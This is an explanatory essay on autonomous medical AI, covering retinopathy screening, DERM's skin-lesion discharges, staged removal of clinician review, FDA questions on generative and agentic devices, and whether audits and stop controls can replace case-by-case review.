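A human is "in the loop" when software needs approval to act, and "on the loop" when it acts unless someone stops it. The difference matters most when a doctor is too busy to respond, because software that needs her approval will wait, while software she can only veto will go ahead. A veto suits a wearable defibrillator, because a wearer who needs the shock is usually unconscious and cannot approve it. But a system that sent discharge letters at five o'clock unless a doctor objected would send more letters unread on busy days.

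The version of the X-ray tool that sorts the reading list also acts unless someone stops it. The radiologist can move a film back up, but the tool doesn't warn her before moving one down, so her veto is much weaker than the defibrillator wearer's.

### Autonomous retinopathy screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best before the patient notices any loss of sight, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), the first device that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images.

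Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the device, and his colleagues ran the original trial at ten US primary care sites. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and analysed results from 819. Clinic staff took the photographs, and a specialist reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. The software identified 87.2% of the patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The researchers had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

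The device can work alone largely because its task is narrow. It is authorised for people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. Anyone with symptoms such as floaters or persistent loss of vision should see an eye specialist instead. If the photographs are too poor to grade, the software gives no result. The operator then retakes them, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary, and refers the patient if that fails too. When the photographs can be graded, the result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to return for screening in 12 months.

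Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have more than mild retinopathy. At the trial's accuracy, the software refers 87 of them, along with 84 patients who don't need it. The other 829, including the 13 it missed, are due back in a year, and nobody looks at their photographs in the meantime. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, and the next screening may find some of the missed cases. But a feature that caused a miss once may do so again, so the clinic can't assume that the software will find 87% of the 13 next year. The software also doesn't look for glaucoma, which an eye specialist might have noticed.

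More recent evidence is strongest on access to screening. In 2024 Risa Wolf and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 164 people aged 8 to 21, who were younger than the authorised age. Everyone offered the autonomous test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of those who received a referral and education. In the AI group, 25 of the 81 people had an abnormal result, but only 16 of those 25 then saw an eye specialist. A referral rule helps the other nine only if someone at the clinic follows up with them. The trial was too small and short to show whether screening saved anyone's sight.

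One product's results are a poor guide to another's. In 2021 Aaron Lee and colleagues ran seven retinopathy algorithms from five companies on photographs of almost 24,000 US veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, measured against graders from the veterans' health system.

### Discharging patients with moles

DERM, software that assesses skin lesions, has a riskier task, because a missed melanoma can spread before anyone looks again. Skin Analytics' *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS FT pioneers autonomous AI dermatology* reports that a dermatologist at the London hospital reviews lesions that DERM flags as possibly cancerous or pre-cancerous. The hospital discharges patients whose lesions DERM classifies as benign, without a dermatologist validating the result. Autonomous discharge is attractive because only 6% of urgent skin cancer referrals in the UK turn out to be cancer, according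 to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*.

Health Tech Digital reports that DERM is certified for use without clinician review in Class III, the highest-risk class under EU device law. NICE allows NHS hospitals to use it while they collect more evidence. They must monitor its performance regularly, and a health professional must review the results of patients with black or brown skin. This review requirement restores case-by-case review for patients about whom there is less evidence, while the software acts more independently for everyone else.

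NHS England's *Exploring the future* also says that, as a safety net, anyone whose lesion the software judges benign should receive detailed advice on checking their skin. Six months later, the hospital should text them a reminder with instructions on how to come back.

Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, which NHS England commissioned, draws on 33,693 lesions that DERM assessed, including 835 melanomas. It gives a figure of 99.8%, apparently the share of lesions cleared of melanoma that were free of it. Because melanomas made up only 2.5% of the lesions, a program that called every lesion harmless would score 97.5%. If 99.8% holds in practice, about 20 of every 10,000 patients the software clears will have a melanoma.

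The economic evidence is weaker than Skin Analytics suggests. The company says its modelling continues to show greater efficiency and clinical value. An evaluation by NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research group, found higher costs and worse health effects at two of four sites, apparently including Chelsea and Westminster, and lower costs and better health effects at the other two. Removing the dermatologist's second read slightly improved both costs and health effects at every site. But the evaluators called the study broadly inconclusive because of inconsistent data, so the improvement gives only modest support for removing that review.

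### Could a manufacturer remove confirmation in stages?

DeepX raised this question about its skin-lesion tool, Dermosight, in the MHRA's AI Airlock. In a pharmacy, staff use specialist equipment to photograph suspicious lesions, and a clinician confirms the software's assessment. The company wanted to know whether a PCCP could let it gradually reduce that confirmation.

A plan might have three stages:

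1. A clinician confirms every result.
2. A clinician confirms every suspicious result and a random half of the benign ones.
3. A clinician confirms every suspicious result and a random tenth of the benign ones.

The company would move to the next stage only if missed cancers stayed below an agreed limit, and would go back if they rose.

The argument for letting software act without case-by-case review is that a clinician's check can itself cause delays and errors. Suppose the tool judges 1,000 lesions benign and two of them are cancers. A clinician who checks all 1,000 finds one of the two but also sends 30 patients with harmless lesions to hospital. Removing her check would leave one more cancer undetected but spare 30 patients a needless visit. If those 30 appointments would have delayed other patients' diagnoses, removing the check might do more good than harm. Nobody can tell without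 measuring both effects, and a staged plan would at least require the company to do so.

The argument for reassessing a tool when clinicians stop reviewing each case is that the original evidence described the tool and a clinician working together. The manufacturer's risk file probably counted the clinician as a risk control. Without that control, the tool has to be safe on its own. The MHRA accepts that removing case-by-case review may alter the device's risk profile, its class and the assumptions behind its original assessment.

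According to MHRA's account of its February 2026 workshop, participants also thought that reducing oversight or increasing automation was more likely to be a significant change, though they didn't settle how to classify it. They agreed that any change that raises the risk class should fall outside a PCCP. That rule might not be enough in Great Britain, where software that supports a diagnosis and software that makes one alone can belong to the same class.

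MHRA has not ruled on DeepX's question. A fresh assessment seems right before the first patient goes home without a clinician having seen the result, which in the invented plan means before stage 2. This is slower than DeepX might like, but moving from checking every patient to checking half of them changes who is responsible for the other half, and a regulator should review that change separately. A PCCP could still specify what data to collect during stage 1, so that the manufacturer has good evidence when it applies.

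### Pilots in 2026

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose software renews common prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions without a doctor approving each renewal. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software took over. If they found no serious errors in those 250, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 12 in 1,000. The announcement contained no results from the pilot.

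The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets companies collect real-world data on digital health products without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. MedTech Dive describes the programme but reports no outcomes, so the programme isn't yet evidence that such products are safe.

### The FDA's questions about generative devices

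DERM and the retinopathy software choose from a few fixed answers, while a generative device can produce almost any text. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether existing law would permit the ideas. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington says formal policy could take months or years, as it did after the agency's 2019 discussion paper.

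**Two axes of risk.** The first axis is how independently a function acts. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels: non-directive information, information that directs an action, action under a health professional's supervision, and full autonomy. The second axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples from the paper:

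| | Less serious consequences | More serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

The FDA's levels do not separate acting after approval from acting unless stopped, and "supervision" could describe either. A future version should distinguish them.

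Under the FDA's approach, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive. The agency would also consider how a conversation might develop, because a chat that starts with general information can end with instructions. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a harm.

Lenz compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a tool's independence isn't the same as its probability of causing harm. An autonomous tool that is nearly always right may harm fewer people than a poor one that doctors have to check. Covington adds that the FDA does not explain how the grid relates to the existing device classes or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

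**Competency assessment.** The FDA is considering an approach loosely modelled on clinician exams and licensing. Manufacturers would first run standard tests of safety, clinical skill and consistency across patients and conditions. These might check whether the device escalates an emergency in time, calculates a dose by weight, or gives the same answer when a patient rephrases the question. They would then confirm performance in more realistic conditions, possibly using old patient records, shadow deployment, trained actors, expert review of real cases or a prospective study. The FDA would assess the finished device, including its prompts and safeguards, because good scores for the underlying model would not show that the device works.

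One remaining control is monitoring in proportion to risk. The law firm WSGR describes three possible methods: repeating the tests on a schedule and after changes, having independent clinicians review samples, and looking for drift. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares companies' applications, strongly favours this and says that studies before release can bankrupt companies. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The trade makes most sense for functions with mild consequences or with a clinician between the software and the patient. With a fully autonomous function, the first patients would be exposed to the uncertainty with nobody checking their cases.

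A company that supplies a language model could voluntarily submit a confidential file to the FDA describing the model's training data, its known failures and how the company will announce updates. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file with the supplier's permission. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Suppliers that sell mostly to other industries may have little reason to take part.

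The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), submitted to the docket on 19 October, supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria for placing a product on them. It also opposes treating functions as riskier just because patients use them. The FDA has a reason to consider this, since patients often can't check an answer, but the Chamber is right that information for a later appointment carries less risk than advice to change a dose today. The Chamber also rejects broad claims of "competency" and asks for tests of specific tasks. This objection is fair because a doctor who passes an exam has abilities that the exam takes for granted, and a model with the same score may lack them.

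Others want the FDA to go further. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still too loose. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. The Chamber, by contrast, asks the FDA to keep software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device out of the framework. Owens and Abinader spoke in press interviews, so their views are not a sample of the comments in the docket.

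### Agents that carry out several steps

An agent plans a task and uses other software to complete it. It might read a blood test, change a dose, send the prescription and book a follow-up. According to Covington, the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents but asks whether they need extra evaluation and oversight. Innolitics reports that the proposed tests would check whether an agent plans within safe limits, detects when a tool has failed, and waits for a human before doing anything irreversible.

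Small error rates add up over several steps. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes the task correctly about 90% of the time. A clinician who sees just the final summary may not notice that one step used another patient's blood test.

Stopping an agent can also be dangerous. Suppose a nurse presses stop after the agent has cancelled a patient's old blood thinner but before it has prescribed the new one. The patient now has neither drug. The manufacturer therefore has to define a safe state for every point in the task, and the stop control should show the nurse which steps the agent has finished.

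The FDA asks whether a second agent could do some of the monitoring. Suppose the first agent makes errors in 10 of 1,000 tasks and the second catches 80% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all 10, two remain. If both agents use the same underlying model and share a blind spot that hides half the errors, six remain. The manufacturer should test the second agent on errors that clinicians have found, including ones the first agent missed in its own work.

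A manufacturer can also keep the language model away from the medical decision. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, follows up patients between visits. Innolitics says the software uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol for the medical decisions. Clinicians can read such a protocol before the software treats anyone, which gives them more control than reading a sample of conversations afterwards. Despite UpDoc's clearance, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA has not yet authorised a generative AI device. Perhaps the department doesn't count products whose medical decisions follow fixed rules.

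### Can limits, audits and an off-switch replace case review?

Clinicians who no longer review each case can still set limits, audit a sample of cases and stop the service. Whether this gives them real control depends on how much harm the software can do before they stop it.

Suppose an autonomous skin service discharges 1,000 patients a week, including two whose cancer it missed, and a fault then doubles that number to four. Dermatologists audit 100 discharges a week and, on a generous assumption, spot every cancer in their sample. Without the fault, they would expect to find five cancers over 25 weeks, so they raise the alarm if they find at least ten. With the fault, they have only a 54% chance of finding that many, and by the end of the 25 weeks the service has discharged 50 extra patients with cancer. A fault that made 5% of discharges wrong would almost certainly appear in the first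 week's sample, but it would also have affected 50 patients by the end of that week.

The service could detect small faults sooner by checking its discharge list against later cancer diagnoses, though these may take months to arrive. It could also rerun the software every night on images of known cancers, which would quickly expose a bad update but not a change in the patients or in how staff take photographs.

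Like a rollback, stopping the service protects only future patients. To find missed melanomas among the patients it has already sent home, dermatologists would have to review 25,000 sets of images again, which would take 1,250 hours at three minutes each. Recalling a patient can't reverse the spread of a melanoma. Retinopathy is better suited to autonomous screening because it usually leaves more time to correct a mistake. A clot-dissolving drug may leave almost no time, since it can cause bleeding in the brain within hours. Software should normally need a clinician's approval for an irreversible action, unless waiting would do more harm, as it would with the defibrillator.

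The hospital also needs staff who can take over from the software. Reviewing 1,000 patients a week at three minutes each takes 50 hours, more than one dermatologist's working week. The MHRA reports that participants in the workshop on updates warned that going back to working without AI could be unrealistic. They were also unsure how device law and NHS safety standards divide responsibility for keeping the service running.

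A primary care clinic that uses software to screen for retinopathy may never have had anyone who could read the photographs. If it switches the software off, its patients must see an eye specialist, and in Wolf and colleagues' trial only 22% of patients who relied on a referral had an eye exam within six months. A doctor who suspects a fault might therefore reasonably hesitate to stop the screening. She could decide more easily if the clinic had arranged in advance for an outside reading centre to take over, and had paid for enough of its time to cover the weeks an investigation might last.
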